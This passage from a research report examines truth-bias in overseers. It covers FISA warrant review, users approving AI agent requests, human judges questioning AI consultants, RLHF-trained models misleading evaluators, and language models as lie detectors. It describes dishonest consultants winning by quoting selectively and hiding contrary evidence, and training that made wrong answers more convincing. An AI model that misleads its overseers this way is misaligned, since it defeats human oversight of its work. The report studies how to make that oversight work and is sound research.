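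In 2018 the court received 1,318 applications, according to the administrative office of the federal courts. It granted 985 as proposed, modified 261, denied 42 in part and denied 30 outright. Critics had for years called the court a rubber stamp because it rejected almost nothing, but judges who modify a fifth of applications are evidently reading them. They can still correct only the problems they can see in the material before them.

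In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General published a review of four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, all of which the court had approved. The review found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI presented Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious. It left out that another US agency had told it that Page had been approved as that agency's "operational contact" for several years and had told the agency about some of these contacts. The judges didn't know this and couldn't have learned it by reading the applications more carefully. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause.

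One politically charged investigation may not be typical, so the Inspector General's office then audited 29 other applications. FBI rules require agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual statement. The auditors couldn't find the files for four applications, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported statements. In their final report in 2021, the auditors counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules. The Justice Department also reviewed the 29 applications and found 209 errors, but considered only four of them material.

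Those results suggest that most of the mistakes were minor. They are weaker evidence about omissions, because checking each statement against a document catches only false or unsupported statements. An application that left out every inconvenient fact could pass if the statements it did include were all documented. Anyone looking for omissions has to start from the investigators' records and ask what the application should have mentioned, as the Inspector General did in the Page case.

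The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 had already given the court a way to hear from someone other than the government. The court keeps a list of outside advisers, called amici curiae, and is expected to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate. This provision was designed for disputes about law, but the problem with the Page applications was that they omitted facts. An adviser who saw only the government's application would have lacked the same facts as the judge. To find the omissions, the adviser would have needed access to the FBI's files and time to search them.

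### Approving requests from AI agents

People now make a similar decision many times a day when an AI agent asks for permission to run a command or change a file. The agent usually knows more than the user about what the command will do, and nobody argues against the request. In 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of these requests. The company worried about "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

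The 93% approval rate is compatible with fatigue but doesn't establish it, for the same reason that 98% doesn't establish it in Utah. Most requests are steps in a task the user has just assigned, and most are probably harmless. If 93% deserved approval, a user who read each one carefully could have produced the same rate. Refusals are just as hard to interpret, since a user may reject a safe command because they prefer a different approach. The rate also excludes people who switched the requests off.

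An outcome test is easier here than in a court. Researchers can plant requests that a careful user should refuse in a test project, such as a command that deletes files unrelated to the task, and compare their approval rate with that of ordinary requests. If users approved 95% of the ordinary requests and 90% of the harmful ones, requiring their approval would provide very little protection. If they instead approved only 20% of the harmful ones, it would block most of them. The overall approval rate could be about 95% in both cases if harmful requests were rare enough.

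## Human judges questioning a single expert

The experimenters in a consultancy know which claims judges should believe, unlike researchers who study warrants or coding tools. They can therefore count how often judges believe an honest consultant and how often judges catch a dishonest one.

Most of what is known about human judges questioning a single expert comes from four studies published between 2023 and 2026. The two oldest, from 2023 and 2024, are partly out of date because the models that played the consultant were far weaker than current ones.

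### Student debaters as consultants

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies between February and August 2023. The 19 participants were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. They served as both experts and judges, so someone judging a consultancy might have played a dishonest consultant in an earlier one.

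With human experts, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and remains so after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.049). The team introduced consultancy only in June, after participants had practised debate for months, which may have favoured debate.

Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of the honest ones. Those figures give a d' of about 1.4 and a criterion of about −0.5, close to the discerning judge in the first section. The d' is far above the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for people judging strangers' messages, which isn't surprising because these judges could ask questions and demand verified quotations.

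A consultant can win without inventing anything, as happened with a question about the story *The Cool War*. Pashkov, a Russian agent, sells small arms to some Cubans, and the judge has to work out why. The right answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans. The consultant argued instead that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans, and quoted his remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States". The judge did not reach the right answer. In a debate on the same question, one expert used the same remark, but the other quoted a later passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge of that debate finished 99% sure of the right answer.

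Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of error in the 25 or so consultancies that judges got wrong, sometimes assigning more than one per session. In 52% of them, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge followed a mistaken intuition in 24% and overlooked a clear argument for the right answer in 20%. Rhetoric or style won the judge over in only 8%.

The judges weren't naive. In regular feedback sessions, participants reviewed what had gone wrong and collected advice for judges:

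- demand a lot of quotations, and ask the consultant to extend particular ones;
- ask for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hasn't mentioned, even parts picked at random;
- put the best case for the other answer to the consultant, who then has to look for evidence against it;
- don't believe a consultant just for being responsive.

They also worked out replies for the dishonest consultant. If a judge asks for evidence on the other side, the consultant can say the story contains none. The consultant can also appear to cooperate, especially if the judge has started to wonder why the question would offer an answer that nothing supports.

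People who trade tips like these have left Levine's truth-default. They expected lies, looked for them, and still missed 40%.

The judges' overconfidence was a bigger weakness than their inaccuracy. Under the scoring rule, a judge who reports 50% at the start and stops scores −1. Judges of a human consultant averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds accounts for only about 0.2 of that. They were right three times out of four, but they were so confident when wrong that they scored no better than if they had stayed at 50%. In debates, the average score was −0.89.

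### GPT-4 as a dishonest consultant

In another 76 consultancies, the consultant was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Judges were right in 80% of them. The pattern reversed, with judges right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one.

This counts against a simple credulity account, in which people tend by default to believe whoever is speaking. That tendency should make judges do better with honest consultants than with dishonest ones, whether the consultant is a student or a model. Judges did do better with honest student consultants, but they accepted GPT-4's answer in only about 44% of sessions, so they leaned slightly towards rejecting it.

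GPT-4 was a poor liar. It quoted an average of 169 new characters per round, compared with 402 for human consultants, and 26% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges found that it often gave itself away when they asked about the other answer, and that asking it to summarize the whole story could also expose it. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie gave judges a strong reason to reject its answer, but that they had no equally strong reason to accept its answer when it was honest. A judge who had found no lie could still wonder whether one more question would expose one.

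On this explanation, the judges' verdicts followed the evidence they could get, and they struggled with human consultants because the consultants knew what to leave out. Street's adaptive account fits this well, since it predicts people use good cues when they have them. Levine's theory can accommodate it too, because these judges were already suspicious and a botched lie provides the evidence needed to cross the second threshold.

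With only about 38 sessions of each kind, the gap between 74% and 87% could easily be chance. The contrast between dishonest students, whom judges caught 60% of the time, and a dishonest GPT-4, which they caught 87% of the time, is less likely to be chance, but it may not hold for models newer than the 2023 one tested. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 lied badly partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and the researchers made only a limited effort to prompt it to deceive better. There is little reason to expect a later model to give up the right answer when the judge asks for a summary.

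### Consultants selected for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of science fiction questions with a better advocate. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one. Software marked which quotations were genuine. A consultant had three turns of up to 300 words.

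The researchers recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

Judges did worst when the consultant defended the wrong answer, so the reversal Michael and colleagues saw with GPT-4 did not recur. A further experiment, with 519 judgements, used weaker consultants (Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5). The gap between honest and dishonest consultants was smaller there, as one would expect if it depends on how well the consultant can argue for something false.

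Half of the design tested whether it helps judges to ask their own questions. In the interactive version, the human judge questioned the consultant. In the static version, another copy of GPT-4 Turbo asked the questions, and the human only read the transcript. Results did not differ significantly between the two versions. Lie-detection experiments have similarly found that people who talk to a speaker are no better at judging them than people who only watch.

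Khan and colleagues also read and labelled every session that ended in a wrong verdict. Their labels, which can overlap, are the clearest evidence so far of how people reach wrong verdicts when they face a single advocate.

| What went wrong | Share of consultancy errors |
|---|---|
| Judge couldn't extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer | 74% |
| Judge went along with a wrong consultant who had no plausible evidence | 14% |
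| Consultant for the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% |
| Judge misread the session or missed key evidence | 11% |

The second row comes closest to default credulity in the strict sense. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, so this row accounts for about 3% of all consultancies.

In the typical error, the consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that would have refuted it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, the consultant gave none. An honest consultant may also give none, because none exists, so the judge can't tell whether evidence is being hidden. This is the problem of omission described earlier, with a consultant who hides contrary evidence nearly every time.

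The labels may still understate credulity. A judge who failed to extract evidence, and so remained ignorant, could have reported a probability near 50%. Khan and colleagues let judges report anything from 5% to 95%, and found that confidence matched accuracy less well in consultancy than in debate. Debate remained more accurate at every cut-off when the least confident verdicts were discarded. Judges also differed far more from one another when the consultant was wrong than when the consultant was right.

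### When training rewards human approval

In these two studies, the experimenters told the consultant to be persuasive or selected its most persuasive arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human approval has a similar effect without anyone intending it. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether each of a model's answers, given before or after this training, was correct. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 18.3 points on programming problems.

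In this report's terms, lie accuracy fell by those amounts. The result is less secure than it looks, however, because other researchers later reported bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic, and they did not find the effect when they corrected one of the experiments.

### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims on which people already have views, whereas judges of an unfamiliar story start with no view of the answer. The claims were 121 statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One compared homemade cloth masks with surgical ones. From a pool of 650 people, the study recruited 34 who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views.

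Each judge first called the claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. The judge then spent three rounds with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which could cite reference sources, and answered again afterwards. In 448 consultancies, GPT-4o defended whichever answer it was assigned, and in 448 debates, two copies of it defended opposite answers.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same, at 60.0% compared with 61.4% before. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptical judges. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the sceptics' difference could be chance (p = 0.2).

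When the consultant contradicted a mainstream judge's first answer, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. These figures combine sessions in which the judge was initially right with those in which the judge was initially wrong. Taken separately, the changes were much larger, with accuracy falling in the first group and rising in the second.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Mainstream judges right at the end | Sceptical judges right at the end |
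|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong, disagrees | 39.5% of 76 | 60.9% of 64 |
| Wrong | Right, disagrees | 77.5% of 40 | 72.1% of 43 |
| Right | Right, agrees | 91.2% of 68 | 88.1% of 67 |
| Wrong | Wrong, agrees | 9.3% of 43 | 27.7% of 47 |

In the study by Rahman and colleagues, three in five mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up after talking to a consultant that was wrong. Across both groups, judges whom the consultant contradicted ended up agreeing with it about 60% of the time. These figures look more like deference than the resistance that Rahman and colleagues say disagreement often provokes.

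The judges switched to the consultant's answer 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong, so they weren't following blindly. Many of their first answers were probably near-guesses, since only 61% were correct, and it isn't odd to abandon a guess. But a consultant who is wrong half the time is a worse guide than those first answers, unless its arguments help the judge tell whether it is right.

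We can calculate from the same table how the conversation changed the judges' sensitivity and criterion if we count a judge as saying "true" when the judge's answer matches the consultant's. Before the conversation, judges agreed with 62% of the consultants who were right and 39% of those who were wrong. Afterwards, they agreed with 84% and 63%. Sensitivity (d') barely rose, from 0.58 to 0.67, while the criterion dropped from about zero to −0.66. The conversation made judges more willing to accept the consultant's answer but hardly better at telling whether it was right.

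Sceptical judges gave up right answers less often than mainstream judges did. This may be because people who doubt official accounts of COVID-19 are also slower to trust an AI system that cites scientific papers, though the study didn't test that explanation. Each person judged several claims, so the sessions aren't fully independent, and the differences between the groups are less certain than they would be with the same number of independent sessions.

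Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, compared with about 10 points in debate. Rahman and colleagues assessed confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Consultancy judges scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%, while debate judges scored 0.231.

### Unfamiliar science, one session each

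*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and used the strongest consultant, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. One concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea as unworkable. An advocate for the false statement had to argue throughout as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

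The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. Participants chose between the two statements, rated their confidence, saw three rounds of argument with at most 100 words a turn, and chose again. Each person took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 |
| Right before | 51.25% | 41.30% |
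| Right after | 48.75% | 57.61% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 22.5% | 4.35% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.0% | 20.65% |
| Average confidence before and after | 57.4, then 73.4 | 58.2, then 67.9 |

The improvement under debate is significant (p = 0.028), and the small decline under consultancy is not. These results don't show that debate beat consultancy, because the difference between the two changes could be due to chance, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of that difference for human judges.

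The published percentages allow a rough significance test. Final accuracy was 53 out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy, a difference that chance would produce about one time in four. Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives a p-value of about 0.03, without correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. This second test also favors debate because the debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

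Looking separately at people who began right and people who began wrong makes the comparison depend less on the starting points. Consultancy corrected 16 of the 39 people who began wrong (41%) and debate corrected 19 of 54 (35%), so a lone consultant was no worse at correcting people. The difference was among those who began right, where 18 of 41 abandoned the right answer in consultancy, compared with 4 of 38 in debate. A gap that size is very unlikely to be chance, although the comparison was chosen after seeing the results. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

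Participants in consultancy became 16 points more confident, but their accuracy stayed level. Carro and colleagues break down the human results by what participants believed beforehand, not by whether the consultant was right, so readers can't calculate truth accuracy and lie accuracy from them. Participants switched from right to wrong answers about as often as from wrong to right, as one would expect if people often adopted the consultant's answer and the consultant was right about half the time.

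### What the judges knew about the odds

In all four studies, consultants were wrong about half the time by design, but the judges' ability to know this varied widely. Judges who know the odds no longer assume by default that they are being told the truth, so how much they believe a consultant is weak evidence of how much someone who asks a chatbot a question at home would believe the answer.

The judges at New York University knew the most about the consultant. They had the role explained to them, could play it themselves, and saw the correct answer after every session. Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, but these judges worked through several batches of practice questions. They also judged debates, where they could see the same model defend opposite answers with equal conviction. Many of Rahman and colleagues' judges also saw debates. Carro and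 colleagues' participants had one session and no feedback, and the study doesn't report what they were told about how often the consultant would be wrong. They are the closest of the four groups to ordinary users, but being asked which of two contradictory statements was correct still gave them more of a prompt to doubt than most people get.

Accuracy after consultancy was roughly higher in studies where judges knew more about the odds: 74% to 80% at New York University, 78% for Khan and colleagues, 60% for Rahman and colleagues and 49% for Carro and colleagues. These results don't show that knowing the odds helped, because the studies differed in other ways too. The first two gave judges verified quotations from a story that settled the question. In the other two, judges had to rely on a model's account of the scientific evidence, and they began with their own opinions, many of which were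 wrong.

Where truth accuracy and lie accuracy can be calculated from the results, the judges differ as much in their bias as in their sensitivity. The figures for human consultants assume that half of them were honest.

| Consultant and judges | Honest consultants believed | Dishonest consultants caught | Consultant's answer accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 88% | 60% | 64% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
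| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 87% | 44% | 1.77 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 37% | 73% | 0.67 | −0.66 |

An acceptance rate above 50% is truth-bias, but for a judge of consultancies it isn't necessarily a mistake. In the earlier calculation about omissions, a judge who found no flaw could put the chance of honesty at only 53%, but the judge has to pick an answer, and the consultant's is still the better choice. A judge who reasoned this way in every session would be making the best use of poor evidence, even while siding with nearly every consultant whose argument showed no flaw under questioning.

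Such a judge would not feel sure, so the confidence figures are better evidence of credulity than the verdicts. At New York University, judges were overconfident with human consultants across almost the whole range of probabilities, but in debates with human experts they were overconfident only near certainty. Rahman and colleagues' judges did worse on the Brier score than they would have by always reporting 50%, and Carro and colleagues' participants grew more confident without becoming more accurate. Judges in all these settings seem to have treated an advocate's unrebutted case as stronger evidence than it was, much as the students in Brenner and colleagues' experiments did after reading one side of a lawsuit.

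None of the four studies varied what judges were told about the odds that the consultant was right while keeping everything else the same. An inexpensive study could do this by telling one group of judges nothing about the odds, a second that half the consultants are wrong, and a third, falsely, that nine in ten are right. The results would help distinguish a prior belief from a truth-default. A truth-default should show up in the transcripts as fewer and easier questions from the first group.

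## Language models in lie-detection tests

Researchers give language models much the same lie-detection test they give people. The model reads a message or watches a recording and decides whether the writer or speaker was lying, usually with no chance to ask questions. The test is simpler than a consultancy, but it measures how readily a model answers "true" from the message alone.

*Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2024) is an early comparison of human and chatbot judges. It used nearly 1,000 verdicts from people and from three chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's LaMDA. People judged 59% to 64% of messages to be true, depending on how the question was worded, while the chatbots judged 67% to 99% to be true. With a neutrally worded question, the chatbots accepted almost every honest message and caught about 1% of the lies.

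GPT-4 also failed to raise the possibility of deception when nobody asked about it. In Levine's terms, it didn't leave the truth-default. This failure may matter more in practice than its verdicts, because a model that summarizes a document or acts on another model's report usually isn't told to consider whether the text is deceptive.

The chatbots did best when the question included the fact that half the messages were lies. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, mostly because they said "true" less often. Their pooled truth and lie accuracies give a d' (sensitivity) of about 0.50 with the neutral question and 0.64 with the base rate, while the criterion (response bias) moved from about −2.6 to −0.5.

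### Eight models and 200 hotel reviews

In *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) repeated part of this work with newer models. They took 200 hotel reviews from a well-known collection, half by real guests and half by people paid to invent a stay. Eight models judged each review under three prompts, giving 4,800 verdicts. In the first prompt, the researchers asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. In the second they noted that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and in the third they stated that half the texts were deceptive.

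Barkett and colleagues mainly compared "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary models from the same company. On average, the three reasoning models called 59% of the reviews true, and the three ordinary models called 71% true. Barkett and colleagues suggest that the extra steps interrupt a default tendency to judge statements true.

Large exceptions cast doubt on that explanation. On the neutral prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of reviews true, while its ordinary model V3 called only 60% true. The averages also leave out two of the eight models: OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which called 88.5% of reviews true across the three prompts, and the ordinary model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which called 42% true. Including them reverses the order, with reasoning models averaging about 67% and the others about 64%.

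GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced the original GPT-3.5, which was no longer available, in a check of the earlier findings. On the neutral prompt, it judged 53% of the reviews true, far below the 99% that Markowitz and Hancock found. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Markowitz and Hancock also used other kinds of text and their figure combines three chatbots. Still, a figure for "language models" from one year and one set of texts is a poor guide to how later models will judge other texts.

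The neutral prompt also shows how misleading accuracy can be. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 54.5% of the time and its reasoning model o3 was right 67% of the time, so o3 seems much the better judge. GPT-4.1 accepted 99 of the 100 real reviews and caught 10 of the 100 fakes. With the formulas from the first section,

d' = z(0.99) − z(0.90) = 2.33 − 1.28 ≈ 1.0

c = −(2.33 + 1.28)/2 ≈ −1.8

For o3, which accepted 75 real reviews and caught 59 fakes,

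d' = z(0.75) − z(0.41) = 0.67 + 0.23 ≈ 0.9

c = −(0.67 − 0.23)/2 ≈ −0.2

Measured by d', the two models separated real reviews from fakes about equally well, and nearly all of the difference in their accuracy comes from the criterion. GPT-4.1 called only 11 reviews fake, and 10 of those were fake. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, it would have been right about 70% of the time.

That estimate is uncertain because d' changes quickly when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If GPT-4.1 had rejected three real reviews instead of one, its d' would have been 0.6. A rough 95% interval for GPT-4.1's d' is 0.2 to 1.9, compared with 0.5 to 1.3 for o3. The figures are therefore not evidence that GPT-4.1 is better than o3 at telling real reviews from fake ones, but they do show that its accuracy is poor mainly because it readily believes reviews are real.

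The same calculation for all eight models on the neutral prompt gives a mixed picture.

| Model | Type | Real reviews accepted | Fakes caught | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 99% | 10% | 54.5% | 1.04 | −1.80 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 96% | 7% | 51.5% | 0.27 | −1.61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 95% | 10% | 52.5% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 92% | 33% | 62.5% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
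| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 86% | 53% | 69.5% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary | 64% | 44% | 54% | 0.21 | −0.25 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 75% | 59% | 67% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ordinary | 58% | 52% | 55% | 0.25 | −0.08 |

V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to guessing, so their balanced share of "true" verdicts is not a sign of good judgment. A model that guessed at random with equal odds would also have no truth-bias. The average d' was nearly the same for the four reasoning models (0.67) and the other four (0.62).

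Changing the prompt shifted the models' criterion far more than their sensitivity. Across all eight models, the average share of "true" verdicts was 75% with the neutral prompt, 63% with the prompt that mentioned deception, and 58% with the prompt that gave the base rate. Average accuracy was 58% with all three. Average sensitivity (d') fell from 0.65 to 0.58 and 0.53, respectively, but this drop could be due to chance.

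The eight models reacted very differently when the prompt mentioned deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more likely to call both real and fake reviews fake. It caught 80% of the fakes, up from 53%, but accepted only 39% of the real reviews, down from 86%, and its accuracy fell by ten points. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still called 93% of the reviews true. o3's accuracy rose from 67% to 74.5% because it caught more fakes and rejected almost no additional real reviews. Only o3 responded as advocates of a warning would hope, and with 200 reviews a gain of that size could still be luck.

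### Do the reviews test lie detection at all?

The collection of reviews behind this experiment is the most reused in the field. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, found it in about a quarter of the 289 reports they examined. They also warn that the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fakes from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the two groups differ in who wrote them and why, as well as in honesty. A program can therefore score well by recognizing how paid crowdworkers write.

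In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025), a small neural network trained on the collection classified 90% of the reviews correctly. GPT-4o, given only a few labelled examples in its prompt, scored 74.5%. On statements about people whom the speaker liked or disliked, where the same speakers told both the truth and lies, GPT-4o scored only 55.7% even with examples. It scored 79.6% on courtroom testimony, but those labels came mostly from verdicts, so a model could do well by guessing who sounded guilty.

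The reviews have been public since 2011, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Barkett and colleagues think the effect is negligible. Any effect should have made the models look better than they are, so it can't explain why several of them caught so few fakes.

Loconte and colleagues pooled research on automated lie detection and estimate that these methods classify 74.4% of statements correctly when half are lies. After adjusting for other differences between studies, large language models did 1.2 percentage points worse than simple statistical classifiers. Researchers mostly prompted the language models without training them further. The search for reports ended in March 2025, so the results don't cover later models.

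Even the 74.4% probably overstates the methods' accuracy. Only one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and accuracy dropped by nearly five points when programs were tested on a different collection from the one they had learned from. For some programs, accuracy fell to chance when the kind of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false statements about intentions.

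### Gemini as a suspicious judge

A model can lean towards belief in one setting and disbelief in another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. When the speakers described their feelings about friends, Gemini judged 71.7% of them to be honest and was right 57.7% of the time. When the speakers were interrogated about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be lying.

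According to a Michigan State University news report, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), Gemini caught 85.8% of the lies in one of the studies but accepted only 19.5% of the truths. Those figures give a d' of about 0.2, close to Bond and DePaulo's average for people, and a criterion of about +1.0. Reporting only the lie accuracy would greatly overstate Gemini's ability to tell lies from truths.

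People had scored over 70% on one set of interviews. On the same set, with a realistic mix of honest and dishonest speakers, Gemini was right 15.9% of the time. The Park–Levine formula gives accuracy this low when most speakers are honest and the judge calls most of them liars.

Giving Gemini different identities to play, such as an FBI agent or an undergraduate, made no meaningful difference to its accuracy or bias. The studies had more than 19,000 of these simulated participants, but they were all the same model, so the large number doesn't show how other models would behave.

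A fixed default of belief does not easily explain why Gemini's judgments shifted so much between settings. Street's adaptive account explains the shift more easily, because it holds that a judge with poor cues relies on what is usual in the setting, and someone answering questions about cheating is more likely to lie than someone talking about a friend. Levine can reply that an interrogation is itself a trigger for suspicion. On either account, Gemini seems to have based its verdicts largely on the setting, and within each setting it could hardly distinguish liars from honest speakers.

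### The newest models tested

The most recent test is in Markowitz and Levine's *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026). Four models judged 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, courtroom testimony and interviews about cheating. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were old by then, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were recent, though neither is among the strongest models available now.

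Without special guidance, the models were right 54.6% of the time and called 59.7% of the statements true. Both figures are within three percentage points of Bond and DePaulo's averages for people. If half of the 700 statements were lies, the models' d' was about 0.24, which is also the human average. (Giving the models published theories of deception to consult moved their bias a great deal and their accuracy hardly at all.)

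On these figures, the models show on average a mild truth-bias and very little sensitivity, rather than the extreme credulity of the 2023 chatbots. But an average over four models and five kinds of statement can hide large differences, as the hotel reviews show, and Markowitz and Levine again found that results varied with both the model and the material.

### Arguments that leave no trace of lying

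Low sensitivity to deception is a failing only if the text contains signs of deception. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) doubt that it usually does. They asked people to write a short argument for a given statement, such as "camels store water in their humps", and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer believed the opposite, whether or not the statement was true. The researchers compiled one set of arguments in English and two in German.

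The writers of these arguments were trying to persuade, so the arguments are closer to a lone advocate's case than hotel reviews are. The usual verbal signs of lying, such as vaguer wording or fewer uses of "I", were not significantly associated with deception in any of the three collections. In other researchers' collections, some signs were weakly associated with deception, but the signs differed between collections. Every type of program tested scored near chance on the new arguments, including some that did well elsewhere.

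Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a liar and a debater may write the same way. Someone arguing a case picks the best points and states them fluently, and can do that just as well for a claim they reject. However, the people who wrote the texts had little at stake, and the researchers acknowledge that other features of the text might have revealed more. The finding also concerns arguments, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that a person who invents an experience tends to give less detail about it.

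The experiment also shows how easily instructions can change a model's verdicts. With a simple prompt, four fairly small models called most of the arguments honest, although the prompt told them that the writer's intention mattered more than factual accuracy. When the researchers told small models to reason before answering, this truth-bias reversed and the models called more texts deceptive. One reasoning prompt produced a seemingly good score, mostly because the model had labelled everything deceptive. In larger models (GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama), the truth-bias returned under every prompt, with or without reasoning, and accuracy barely improved. The pattern was similar in German and English.

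Miah and colleagues similarly found no consistent benefit from asking models to explain their verdicts. Together with the results for R1 and o4-mini, this suggests that reasoning mostly shifts the criterion, in a direction that depends on the model, and can't extract evidence that the text doesn't contain.

### Suspicion in a game of Werewolf

The liars in all of these tests are people, but *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models lie to one another in the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who kill another player each night. During the day, all the players debate whom to expel. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players rated how suspicious it seemed.

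The suspicion ratings were slightly better than guessing. The researchers measured them with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive statement is rated higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the players scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Under the usual normality assumptions, that corresponds to a d' of 0.2 to 0.3. The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games.

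The players knew there were werewolves among them and weren't especially trusting. Their average suspicion was around 50% for nearly everyone. The seer and the doctor, who are on the villagers' side, drew at least as much suspicion as the werewolves, apparently because they often had something to hide. This diffuse distrust did little to help the villagers.

The experiment is weak evidence, though. The speakers decided what counted as a lie, and ordinary villagers, who have no secret to keep, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. Even a perceptive player would score badly against such labels. The published figures also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues report that werewolves were deceptive in 31% of their turns, but their own breakdown by role counts 56 of 74 werewolf statements as deceptive, or about 76%.

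### Why models might say "true" too often

Barkett and colleagues credit Markowitz and Hancock with the idea that models learn truth-bias from their training text. People write mostly as though others were honest, and a model that learns to continue such writing would learn the same assumption. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the bias. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, so both had learned from the same text, yet they differed by 32.5 percentage points in how often they called a review true. That gap came from later training or from the reasoning itself.

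If models had only learned from training text to expect most reviews to be genuine, stating the true rate should also have corrected that expectation. The third prompt stated that half the reviews were fake, but GPT-4.1 still called 85% of them true. It behaved more like a judge that needs positive evidence before calling a review fake than like one with a mistaken prior.

The later training is the second possible cause. Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and Barkett and colleagues describe the combination of high truth accuracy and low lie accuracy as sycophantic. That label doesn't fit the experiment well, because the user has expressed no view of the review, which makes the behaviour credulity under Jittham's distinction. Training for agreeableness might still make a model less likely to accuse a stranger of lying. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose developers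 also trained them to be helpful and pleasant, judged most people to be liars under some conditions, which a general tendency to please doesn't predict. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by giving the same reviews to one model before and after its training on human ratings.

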